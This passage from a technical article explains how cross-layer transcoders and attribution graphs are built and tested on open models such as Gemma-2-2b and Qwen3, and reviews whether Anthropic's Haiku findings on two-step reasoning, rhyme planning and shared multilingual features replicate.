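A transcoder trained on varied inputs recovered this mechanism almost exactly. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this input and produced the matching output. The original network had no such feature and processed the input like any other. The sparsity penalty favored memorization because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

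Olah also tried a remedy called Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input the way the original layer does. This removed the memorized feature in the toy model. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't expect perfect matching to be the right goal for real models. Still, he calls mechanistic faithfulness the team's main current concern about transcoders.

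*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a later paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, makes a related criticism specifically about CLTs. It uses a small network known to solve a logical problem in several steps. The CLT can instead represent the network as a set of one-step rules that give the same answers.

For example, suppose a model first checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, then checks in the next layer whether both are true. If each input has two possible values, only four combinations satisfy both conditions. A CLT could have one early feature for each combination that writes the final answer directly into the later layer. The output would be right, but the graph would be missing the second step.

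The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of all a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, the joined vector is only twice as long as for one layer, because length grows with the square root of the number of equal parts. Using one feature to write to several layers can therefore add less to the penalty than activating a new feature at each of them.

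Olah accepted the underlying concern in his note, which came out before this criticism. Ameisen and colleagues had also warned that a CLT's causal structure differs from the original model's. They chose CLTs anyway because the resulting graphs were simpler and scored better on their measures of completeness.

Both toy models suggest that a transcoder can make a computation look more like memorization than it is. For the Dallas prompt, this casts more doubt on the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" than on the route through "Texas". A CLT could have created the shortcut by merging two steps into one, but the same bias would tend to hide the Texas step. The California experiment also supports the Texas route without relying on the graph's edges. None of the reported Dallas interventions isolates the shortcut.

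## Making and testing a graph on an open-weight model

Outsiders can't run an experiment on Haiku to isolate the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", but anyone can trace the same prompt on Gemma-2-2b and then change only the features on one path. These steps are simple, but choosing the transcoders and settings is harder because the graph depends on those choices as well as on the model.

### From a prompt to a graph

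The circuit-tracer library combines a model and its transcoders in one object, a `ReplacementModel`. The user names the model and the transcoder set, and the library loads both from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The `attribute` command then takes a prompt and returns a graph. Neuronpedia runs the same library and requires no coding. The user clicks "New Graph", picks a model and types the prompt. According to Lin, the graph appears a few seconds later.

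For local use, Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2b and up to 40 GB for larger models. Google Colab's free cloud GPUs have just enough memory for Gemma-2-2b. Transcoders often take up far more space than the model, so the library leaves their decoders on disk until it needs them. Extra memory shortens the run because the program moves less data back and forth and handles more nodes at once.

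The running time depends mainly on the number of features, since each one needs its own backward pass through the model. In the documentation for version 0.5.0, Hanna and colleagues list these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | The 10 most likely, or fewer if those already reach 95% of the probability |
| Feature nodes | At most 7,500 |
| Backward passes per batch | 256 |
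| Node pruning threshold | 0.8 |
| Edge pruning threshold | 0.98 |

The cap on features saves memory. The number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and the graph stores a number for every pair of nodes, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times the memory. At four bytes per number, 7,500 nodes take 225 MB and 75,000 would take 22.5 GB.

The default for output tokens can blur a graph when the model is unsure. On one version of the Dallas prompt, Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of 44%, and the next four tokens, which include "not" and "the", add only about 21 percentage points. The ten most likely tokens therefore can't reach 95%, and the graph covers all ten, weighted by their probabilities. A user who cares only about "Austin" can select that token alone, or trace the difference between two tokens' scores. Because the edges are linear,

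$$A_{s \to (\text{Austin} - \text{Sacramento})} = A_{s \to \text{Austin}} - A_{s \to \text{Sacramento}}.$$

Suppose a "say a capital" feature adds 2.0 to the score of "Austin" and 1.9 to that of "Sacramento". Its edge to the difference between the two scores is only 0.1. A Texas feature that adds 1.5 to "Austin" and nothing to "Sacramento" keeps its full 1.5. Tracing the difference therefore highlights features that favor one capital over the other and removes most of the effect of features that favor capitals in general.

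### Pruning, labeling and sharing

The library prunes with Anthropic's algorithm and, by default, Anthropic's thresholds, but users often change the thresholds. The code example in the paper by Hanna and colleagues uses an edge threshold of 0.95, and their link to the Dallas graph uses a node threshold of 0.6, which hides many more nodes than the default of 0.8. A fair comparison of two Gemma graphs requires the same thresholds for both.

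In the viewer, Ctrl-clicking a node pins it to a separate diagram, and holding G while clicking groups nodes into a supernode. Labels deserve the same skepticism as for Haiku, but here the user can test them. The library reports every feature's activation on any text, so a user who labels a feature "Texas" can try it on sentences about Houston, Oakland and the Alamo. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a more systematic test, which compares how a graph's nodes respond to prompts that share a concept but differ in context. That work began with printing out activations and annotating them by hand, which took several days.

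A graph leaves out inactive features, even if the model gave its answer because they were switched off. Ameisen and colleagues found Haiku's "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented Michael Batkin and looking for features active on at least one. Anyone can make this kind of comparison on an open model by generating a graph for a second prompt.

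The web address of a Neuronpedia graph contains the pinned nodes and supernodes, so a link is enough to share an annotated graph. The library's raw graph file is more useful for checking the graph. The library prunes only when it prepares files for the viewer, so the raw file, unlike the public Haiku files, still has every computed node and edge.

Neuronpedia also accepts graphs from other programs, provided the site has an entry for the model. To connect a node to the site's own example texts, the uploader must combine the feature's layer $\ell$ and index $i$ into one number:

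$$n = \frac{(\ell + i)(\ell + i + 1)}{2} + i.$$

Feature 5943 in layer 21, for example, becomes 17,793,573.

The file's optional fields for the transcoders, program and settings are worth filling in, because these details are easy to lose. Hanna and colleagues say they made their Dallas graph with a CLT of 2.5 million features, but the graph they link to appears on Neuronpedia under Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders. The prompt in their chart of the results is also worded differently from the one in the text. Version 0.5.0 of the installable package comes from a copy of the library under another GitHub account, not from the repository given for citation in the documentation. These discrepancies cast little doubt on the Dallas result, but someone trying to match its exact numbers would need to know which transcoders, prompt and package version to use.

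### Changing features and checking the prediction

Before changing anything, the user should write down what the graph predicts. If the Texas features carry the information about which state is meant, suppressing them should weaken "Austin" but have little effect on "say a capital", and the new answer should be another capital. Because this prediction can fail in several ways, it tests the graph better than predicting only that the output will change, which is almost certain to happen.

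In the library, each change consists of four values: the layer, the token position, the feature number and the new activation. The graph's node identifiers put the feature number before the position. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is `20_15589_9`, which means layer 20, feature 15589, position 9, so the first three values are 20, 9 and 15589. Position 9 is "Dallas" because the count starts at zero with a marker for the start of the text. The fourth value is the activation itself, not a multiplier, so if the feature's activation was 6 and the user wants −4 times that, the user enters −24.

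On Neuronpedia, the user pins at least one node, clicks "Steer" and sets a strength. Lin explains how to add a feature that isn't in the graph, such as a California feature for the Dallas prompt, and advises searching the later layers for it.

The library uses iterative patching by default, but it also offers the constrained patching that Anthropic mostly used and a mode for direct effects only. Two people can therefore change the same features by the same amounts and get different results if only one of them keeps the default. In the Dallas experiment, Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, and Gemma's top answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

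The same tools can test the shortcut. The user sets the "Dallas" features to zero and, in the same run, holds the "Texas" features at their original activations. If "Austin" still becomes much less likely, some of the influence of "Dallas" bypasses those Texas features. If the probability of "Austin" barely changes, the shortcut matters little on this prompt. Any Texas features the user has missed would count as part of the shortcut.

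### Models with ready-made transcoders

The library began with two small models. By late 2026 the choice was much wider:

| Model | Ready-made transcoders | Graphs on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | Per-layer; CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million features | Yes |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Per-layer; CLT with 524,000 features | No on-demand graphs listed |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer | 4B, and 1.7B with attention |
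| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer, for base and instruction-tuned versions | Yes |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | CLT | No on-demand graphs listed |

"B" and "M" stand for billions and millions of parameters. Qwen3 comes from Alibaba and GPT-OSS from OpenAI. Neuronpedia added Gemma 3 with version 0.3.1 of the library. The library can also load per-layer transcoders that researchers at Meta trained with a different activation function, and any that users train themselves.

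The Gemma 3 transcoders belong to a large public collection from Google. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe transcoders for every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, as well as models that span several layers. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer for circuit work, because those with 262,000 can take a great deal of compute to run on the bigger models.

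Gemma 3 requires NNSight, an alternative way of running models that supports nearly everything on Hugging Face but is slower and uses more memory. The library also needs the model to fit on a single GPU. The 27B model's weights alone take 54 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than the 40 GB that Hanna and colleagues recommended for larger models in 2025.

Gemma 2 is still the best choice for a first attempt because it runs on free hardware and has three transcoder sets. Google's per-layer set has 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. The smaller cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has the same total, so a user can compare the two designs on one model without a difference in feature count.

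### Per-layer or cross-layer

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) usually gives a graph with shorter paths and less unexplained influence than per-layer transcoders do. On one 18L prompt, the average path length was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On another, the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, respectively. When Ameisen and colleagues averaged over their evaluation prompts, they also found that switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT brought the biggest improvement in their graphs.

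One reason may be the growth of the residual stream, whose length increases roughly exponentially from layer to layer in many models. Normalization divides by that length, so information from an early layer fades unless later layers write it again. A per-layer set needs a feature for each repetition. If one is missing, an error node takes its place and the reader can't trace the path any further back. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking".

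The comparison favored CLTs in one respect. Both sets had 10 million features, but the CLT for 18L had about five times as many parameters, because each of its features has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors, while each feature in a per-layer set has one encoder vector and one decoder vector.

The August 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues corrects for this. Researchers from several organizations trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, using 100 million tokens, with 131,072 features per layer in the per-layer sets and 32,768 in the CLTs. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so a per-layer set has 12 encoder and 12 decoder matrices, or 24 × 131,072 (about 3.1 million) vectors. A CLT has 12 encoder and 78 decoder matrices, or 90 × 32,768 (about 2.9 million) vectors. On 260 prompts, the CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores for the same number of active features,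 though not dramatically higher. The results on Llama 3.2 1B were similar.

A higher replacement score doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is right, and CLT training rewards merging several steps into one. In Anthropic's tests on 18L, per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of a change about as well as CLTs did. The per-layer transcoders had lower normalized squared error one layer later, though in the largest sets their errors then grew slightly faster. It makes sense to look for a path with a CLT first, then use per-layer transcoders to check whether the CLT merged any steps.

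The Gemma 3 transcoders include a skip connection, which adds a linear function of the MLP layer's input to the transcoder's output. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends this design for attribution graphs and calls it strictly beneficial. Lindsey and colleagues report mixed results in the joint review. On GPT-2, skip connections improved per-layer reconstruction but not the replacement score, possibly because they carry errors forward from earlier layers. On Llama, they gave a net advantage. Graph scores are therefore a better test of the Gemma 3 set than reconstruction error.

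In another experiment in the review, one such measure improved while another worsened. The researchers further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders so that the full replacement model would predict the same tokens as the original. The gap between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the graphs explained slightly less.

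### How sparse to make the transcoder

A small graph can come from a transcoder with few active features or from heavy pruning. The joint review compared combinations of the two on GPT-2 and found that a mix worked better than either extreme. The researchers recommend training a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones. For a graph with 20 features per token, the transcoder would have 100 to 200 active features per token.

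This makes sense because the sparsity penalty, which doesn't depend on the prompt, may prevent a rarely useful feature from ever forming during training. Pruning does depend on the prompt, so a feature removed from one graph is still available for the next.

The choice of activation function determines how easily one can hit the target. JumpReLU gave the best CLTs for GPT-2, but it required tuning several settings that affect one another. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the others to zero, so the user only has to pick that number. The usual version keeps the same number at every layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* instead fixes the total across all layers at 360 features per token, so the number can vary by layer. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008, a small gain compared with the difference between 0.37 and 0.61.

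### Training a new transcoder

For most checks, using a ready-made set of transcoders is better than training a new one. A ready-made set is free, other people can inspect the same features, and Neuronpedia already has examples and labels for many of them. Training a new set makes sense when the model has no transcoders or when the existing ones leave large errors on the texts being studied. A new set needs example texts for every feature before anyone can interpret its graphs.

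To estimate the cost, count the parameters. Each of the $F$ features in a CLT has one encoder vector and, on average, $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors, where $L$ is the number of layers. Each vector has $d$ entries, the width of the residual stream. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for $T$ tokens

$$\text{operations} \approx 6\,T F d \left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right).$$

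Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. For 2 million features and 1 billion tokens, the formula gives 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations, close to Anthropic's estimate.

| CLT | Features | Tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic's estimate | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Anthropic's estimate | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |
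| Llama 3.2 1B, actual CLT-Forge run | 1.05 million | 300 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ (from the formula) | 136 |

On a machine with eight H100s, the two estimates come to about 26 hours and 20 days. They assume the chips run at half their maximum speed, which is hard to achieve. At that speed, the Llama run would have taken about 20 H100 hours instead of 136. One run isn't enough for a general rule, but an outsider would be wise to plan for several times Anthropic's estimate.

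Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer, and for a billion tokens of Llama 3.2 1B these take more than 130 TB. EleutherAI's clt-training library computes them during training instead of storing them. It also divides the decoders among GPUs so that the GPUs exchange only the active features. In a test on four A40 GPUs, this used 47.8% of their theoretical capacity, compared with 40% for the more common way of dividing the work.

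The drawback is that the library can't shuffle the tokens, which Ameisen and colleagues recommend doing. The joint review found that training without shuffling was less stable but had little effect on the final transcoder. It suggests that large batches may make shuffling less important. The two groups used different models and training code, so the disagreement is hard to resolve without a direct comparison.

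Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, took the opposite approach and compressed the stored data, which they say reduced it from about 20 TB to 4 TB for their Llama run. Their method stores each number in eight bits, which introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so the CLT learns from slightly distorted data. CLT-Forge also saves computation by looking up only the active features' decoders once few enough features are active.

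Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama. They call CLT-Forge the first open-source implementation for training CLTs on a model with a billion parameters, although EleutherAI designed its library for models of about that size. CLT-Forge's clearer advantage is that it covers the whole process, from storing activations to labeling features automatically and making graphs with circuit-tracer.

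### Graphs that include attention

Ordinary circuit-tracer graphs freeze attention, so, like the Haiku graphs, they don't explain why the model attends where it does. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced an alternative for one open model, Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia can now make graphs of it with a method from the research group OpenMOSS, which represents attention with its own sparse features, called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention), alongside the usual transcoders.

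In these graphs, triangles stand for attention features and circles for transcoder features. Selecting a triangle shows the features that made it attend from one position to another, individually and in pairs. The pairs resemble the QK attributions that Kamath and colleagues introduced for Haiku. The file format stores each pair with a number for its contribution. It also keeps the descriptions of contributing features that pruning removed from the main graph.

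This tool is useful when a graph omits the step the user wants to understand. For a multiple-choice question, it may help explain why the model attended to one option and not another. But the user has to switch to Qwen3-1.7B, which may solve the problem differently from Gemma or fail to solve it.

### When to distrust a result

#### Too many error nodes

No replacement score is high enough to make a graph safe to trust. A low score should be explained, and sometimes the cause is easy to fix. A demonstration in circuit-tracer's documentation applies transcoders for the base version of Gemma 2 to the instruction-tuned version. This is convenient, but the transcoders weren't trained on that model's activations, so larger errors wouldn't be surprising. In GPT-2, the first token has unusually large activations, which distorted the scores in the joint review. To avoid this, the researchers put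 an end-of-text marker before each prompt and left it out of the attribution.

If the cause isn't obvious, it helps to see where the errors are. Errors on "Fact" and the colon hardly matter for the Dallas claim, but large errors that feed into the Texas features do. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues say that errors often block the important circuits altogether. An intervention might still show that the Texas features affect the answer, but the claim should then start with those features, not with "Dallas".

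Pruning can hide the problem if the user recalculates the score from only the remaining edges. The review instead treats each deleted feature's output as part of the error node at the same layer and position, so the score reflects the loss.

#### Another transcoder gives another answer

Feature numbers don't correspond across transcoder sets, so features have to be compared by role. With Gemma 2, the user can make the Dallas graph with each of the three sets and look for features that respond to Texas, get input from "Dallas" and promote "Austin". If features with this role appear in all three graphs, they are unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

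A step missing from the CLT graph is harder to interpret, because the CLT may have merged it or the per-layer transcoders may have added it. The user can check by running an experiment on the model for which the two graphs imply different results. For example, if only the per-layer graph has a Texas step, the user can suppress the Texas features and see whether Gemma names a different capital.

Graphs of neurons provide a check that doesn't depend on a trained transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits made from neuron activations could be about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the outputs of MLP layers, and nearly as small as those made with sparse autoencoders. The method freezes part of each neuron's nonlinear function so that the edges stay linear. If a step shows up in a neuron graph and in graphs from two kinds of transcoder,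 it is probably part of the model's computation.

#### Only an extreme push works

The multiplier alone doesn't tell you how strong an intervention is. A factor of −4 on a barely active feature may change almost nothing, and the same factor on ten strong features may overwhelm the layer. A better measure compares the change with the MLP layer's normal output. For one feature $s$ and a multiplier $M$, it is

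$$\rho^{\ell} = \frac{|M - 1|\; a_s \left\| W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} \right\|}{\left\| y^{\ell} \right\|}.$$

If a feature normally writes a vector 5% as long as the layer's output, removing the feature makes a change 5% as long as that output. Multiplying the feature by −4 makes a change 25% as long, and multiplying it by −39 makes a change twice as long. If the model's answer changes after an intervention that large, the new answer is only weak evidence of how the model normally works.

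The user should try a range of strengths, such as 0, −1, −2, −4 and −8, and record the probability of each relevant answer at each one, rather than report a single strength that worked. A gradual shift from "Austin" to other capitals supports the graph. If the answer doesn't change until −8 and the model then produces nonsense, the features may be only loosely connected to the answer. A supernode with missing members can also need a strong intervention, so the user should look for them before giving up on the claim.

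As a control, it also helps to push unrelated features that are active on the same prompt, with the same ratio at the same layers. If pushing punctuation features also makes Gemma stop answering "Austin", the original result isn't evidence about Texas. The control takes one more run per strength, so there is little reason to leave it out for a model as small as Gemma-2-2b.

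## Which Haiku findings have been repeated on open models

If someone traced the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2b, found a Texas step and confirmed it with the right controls, they would show that the method works outside Anthropic and that Gemma has a mechanism like the one Anthropic reported in Haiku. The result wouldn't confirm the mechanism in Haiku, because the experiment would change nothing inside Haiku.

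### What a repetition can show

By August 2025, attribution graphs had at least three implementations besides Anthropic's own: circuit-tracer, a library from EleutherAI called Attribute, and an internal version at Goodfire. Lindsey and colleagues say in a joint review that these implementations reproduced many of the original findings, although the behaviors studied in small models were often less "exciting" than Haiku's. Goodfire's version is more independent of Anthropic than circuit-tracer is. Goodfire trained its own transcoder and wrote its own program for making graphs, while two of the Anthropic researchers behind the original method co-wrote the circuit-tracer paper.

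Finding a mechanism in an open model is weaker evidence about Haiku than testing Haiku itself, partly because models can do the same task in different ways. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues studied how 23 open models write rhyming couplets. In every model, they could change the second line's rhyme by altering activations at the last word of the first line. Altering them at the line break after that word had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

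Repeating a finding with the same tool can also repeat the tool's errors. If transcoders tend to turn a general rule into a list of special cases, they will do so on Gemma as well as on Haiku, and agreement between the two graphs will be weak evidence for the finding. Repeating the finding with a different method avoids this problem.

Still, a positive result should raise our confidence somewhat. Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that Haiku has a certain mechanism. We expect to find it in Gemma with a probability of 80% if Haiku has it and 50% if Haiku doesn't. If we then find it in Gemma, the probability for Haiku rises to

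$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.71.$$

These numbers are made up, but they show why the increase is modest. Mechanisms common in open models may be common in general, so we might well have found this one in Gemma even if Haiku worked differently.

Failing to find a mechanism in a small model may not lower the probability that Haiku has it at all. If Gemma couldn't name state capitals, we would expect to find no mechanism for it whether or not Haiku had one, so our estimate would stay at 60%. Hanna and Ameisen found a real example when they asked Qwen3 models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Someone who studied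 only the smallest models would have found little sign of planning. A negative result is stronger evidence if the model does the task well and the test would probably have detected the mechanism.

### Two-step reasoning

The Dallas finding has the closest match on an open model. In the joint review's Gemma-2-2b graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Texas features lead to "say Austin" features, and shortcuts go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku's graph has both routes too. Gemma-2-2b is a fairly weak model, so the two-step route doesn't seem to require a large one.

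Hanna and colleagues report that the California swap on Gemma, described earlier, lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and raised that of "Sacramento" to 30%. The next most likely token was "San", at 11%, presumably the start of San Francisco or another Californian city. The swap therefore seems to have been more reliable at changing the state than at keeping the answer a capital.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) extended this test from one pair of states to all 50, using the same model. They made a graph for one city in each state and wrote a program that groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For example, a feature that peaks on "Texas" in several sentences goes into a "Texas" supernode. They then tried to change each state's answer to the capital of every other state by suppressing the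 original state's features and amplifying the target state's, which gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 swaps.

The swaps succeeded in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% when the same number of features was chosen at random from each layer. Birardi and Paulo also let attention patterns change in response to the swaps, whereas the Haiku experiments kept them fixed. This makes the successful swaps more convincing, because fewer of the effects follow automatically from the setup.

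For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the swap as a success if any combination worked. They searched the same way with random features, so luck can't explain the difference. But the 72.8% doesn't measure how often Gemma reasons through the state, because amplifying "say Sacramento" features could produce "Sacramento" without involving the state. The success rate for swaps of state features alone would be a better test of two-step reasoning.

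The study also tested human labeling. With Austin as the target, swapping automatically grouped features succeeded for 40 of 49 states, and swapping human-labeled ones succeeded for 38. Swapping the most influential features regardless of their meaning succeeded for at most 6. So the labels on the Dallas graph carry information that influence scores alone don't.

Success varied widely with the subject. The same procedure worked in 77.8% of swaps between fictional characters and their authors, 41.7% of swaps between products and company founders, and 18.9% of swaps between paintings and painters' first names. These differences may partly reflect Gemma's knowledge of each subject. Even among the states, swaps hardly ever produced some capitals, such as those of Nevada and Vermont, probably because Gemma seldom outputs them anyway.

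Together, these experiments make a Texas step in Haiku more plausible, but the best evidence for it is still the California experiment on Haiku itself. The Gemma results don't measure how much either model relies on the shortcut.

### Planning a rhyme in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph shows features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line begins. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate these word features, which later promote the final word. The researchers had expected Haiku to write most of the line first and look for a rhyme only at the end.

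Several interventions support this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku ended the line with "habit" much more often. They also got it to end with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding a "green" feature from another poem. The same change at any other token had no effect, so the timing in the graph seems right.

The plan also affected the words in between. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for making comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is better evidence of planning than the last word alone, because the model had to restructure the sentence to fit the new ending.

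To see if this worked more generally, the researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include words with similar meanings.

The 70% result measures how often Haiku follows a plan that someone inserts, not how often it makes one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that Haiku may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words.

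### Planning in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behavior in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen also helped lead the Haiku work, so this wasn't an outside test, but he had no obvious reason to want a negative result. They argue that finding information about a future word inside a model isn't enough to show planning, because a model may contain information it doesn't use. They set two conditions:

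1. **Forward planning:** a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later, and not as the very next token.
2. **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

For instance, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas". If this representation makes the model write "Austin" after "is", the example meets the condition for forward planning. It probably doesn't meet the condition for backward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

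The accountant sentence meets both conditions. In Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" activate "say a/an" features, which promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and raising them to five times their usual activation made it more likely. The same interventions also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often choose the wrong article, so these models seem to have an early form of the mechanism. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the planning features work largely through intermediate features.

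For the poems, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B generate 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and the smaller models completed them. Qwen3 14B produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs show a different process from Haiku's, with little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. As the model approaches the end of that line, "near end of line" features make it attend back to the first line, where features for the rhyming sound are active. The model then copies this information forward and uses it to choose the last word.

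To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and added features for another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, not far below their normal rhyming rate. This is reasonable evidence that those features help determine the ending.

The test for backward planning was mostly negative. The researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the change, then had the model finish both while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the model had written the changed lines to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after them, but its success rate was about the same for both.

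The researchers found some signs of planning over shorter distances. In Qwen3 14B, a "say night" feature could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer ordinary prose, the larger models more often produced whole phrases leading up to the word. But such features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

The poem result comes closest to a failed replication of a major Haiku finding. It suggests that models can rhyme well without planning a whole line, so a good rhyme is weak evidence of planning. It doesn't refute the claim about Haiku, because Haiku may plan further ahead than any of these models.

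### A simpler test on 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion without using transcoders. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in *-ight*, and collected 105 opening lines for each. They then calculated the average activations at the end of the lines in each family. To steer a model from *-ing* to *-ight*, they added

$$s = 1.5\left(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

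to the residual stream at one token, where each $\bar{x}$ is the average for one family. This is much simpler than training a transcoder, and any mistakes it makes are unlikely to be the same ones. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

In nearly all of the models, steering at the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The exceptions were a few models that rhymed poorly. One example from Gemma 2 9B resembles the rabbit experiment. After a first line ending in "wing", the model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

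To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from the second lines and asked the model to fill it in without seeing the first line. For example, if a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" in order to reach "trick", the incomplete line should still suggest an *-ick* word. All the models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. After steering, they chose the new family about as often as they had chosen the original one without steering.

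The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results:

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Qwen3 models, up to 14B | 23 models from several families, up to 32B |
| What they changed | Features they could identify as rhyming sounds | The average difference between two rhyme families |
| Evidence for backward planning | The new line makes the new rhyme easier than the old line does | The line suggests its rhyme without the poem's first line |
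| Result | Little backward planning | Backward planning in every model, weaker in small ones |

Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed some, so parts of the original plan may have survived their intervention. They also steered toward the new rhyme while the model was filling in the last word. If this steering was enough to produce the rhyme after any line, it could have hidden a difference between the lines.

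Maar and colleagues' method may instead change too much. Poems whose first lines end in "night" or "bright" may share subjects as well as a sound. Pushing the model toward the average for such poems could make it write about moonlight, and "light" would then be a likely ending even if the model hadn't planned it. The test also can't show whether a model prepared the whole line or only its last few words.

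A closer examination of the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B found two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 that attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. In four examples, setting only these heads' activations to their values under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word.

There is good evidence that open models represent a rhyme early and use it later, but the evidence that they build a whole line around it is mixed. At least two open models use the line break, which is central to the Haiku account, but that isn't the only way to write a rhyme.

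It is also somewhat unclear which units models use to represent a rhyme. The clearest planning features in Haiku stand for whole words, while Qwen3 often has separate features for a vowel and a final consonant. The joint review also found that, to rhyme with "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with dedicated "-ent" features. Lindsey and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models really combine such rough rules or the transcoder has split up a single rule.

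### Shared features across languages

When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, most of the features at the core of the calculation are the same. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing the features for "small" in all three languages with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the language of the answer without changing the question.

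Anthropic measured feature sharing between languages more broadly by comparing the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translation. Overlap is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. If 300 features are active on each text and 100 are active on both, the overlap is 100/500, or 0.2. Overlap was highest in Haiku's middle layers and low near the input and output. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese.

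Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for this pattern in small models they trained themselves. This let them control the training data, which nobody can do with Haiku now that it has been trained. Eight of the models learned English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. Four of these had 12 layers and four had 4 layers. A ninth model, with 12 layers, learned no English.

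The researchers trained CLTs on the models and gave each feature a score for how evenly it responds to the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l.$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the texts activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$, after sampling all languages equally. A feature scores 0 if it responds to only one language, about 0.43 if it responds equally to two and not to the others, and 1 if it responds equally to all five.

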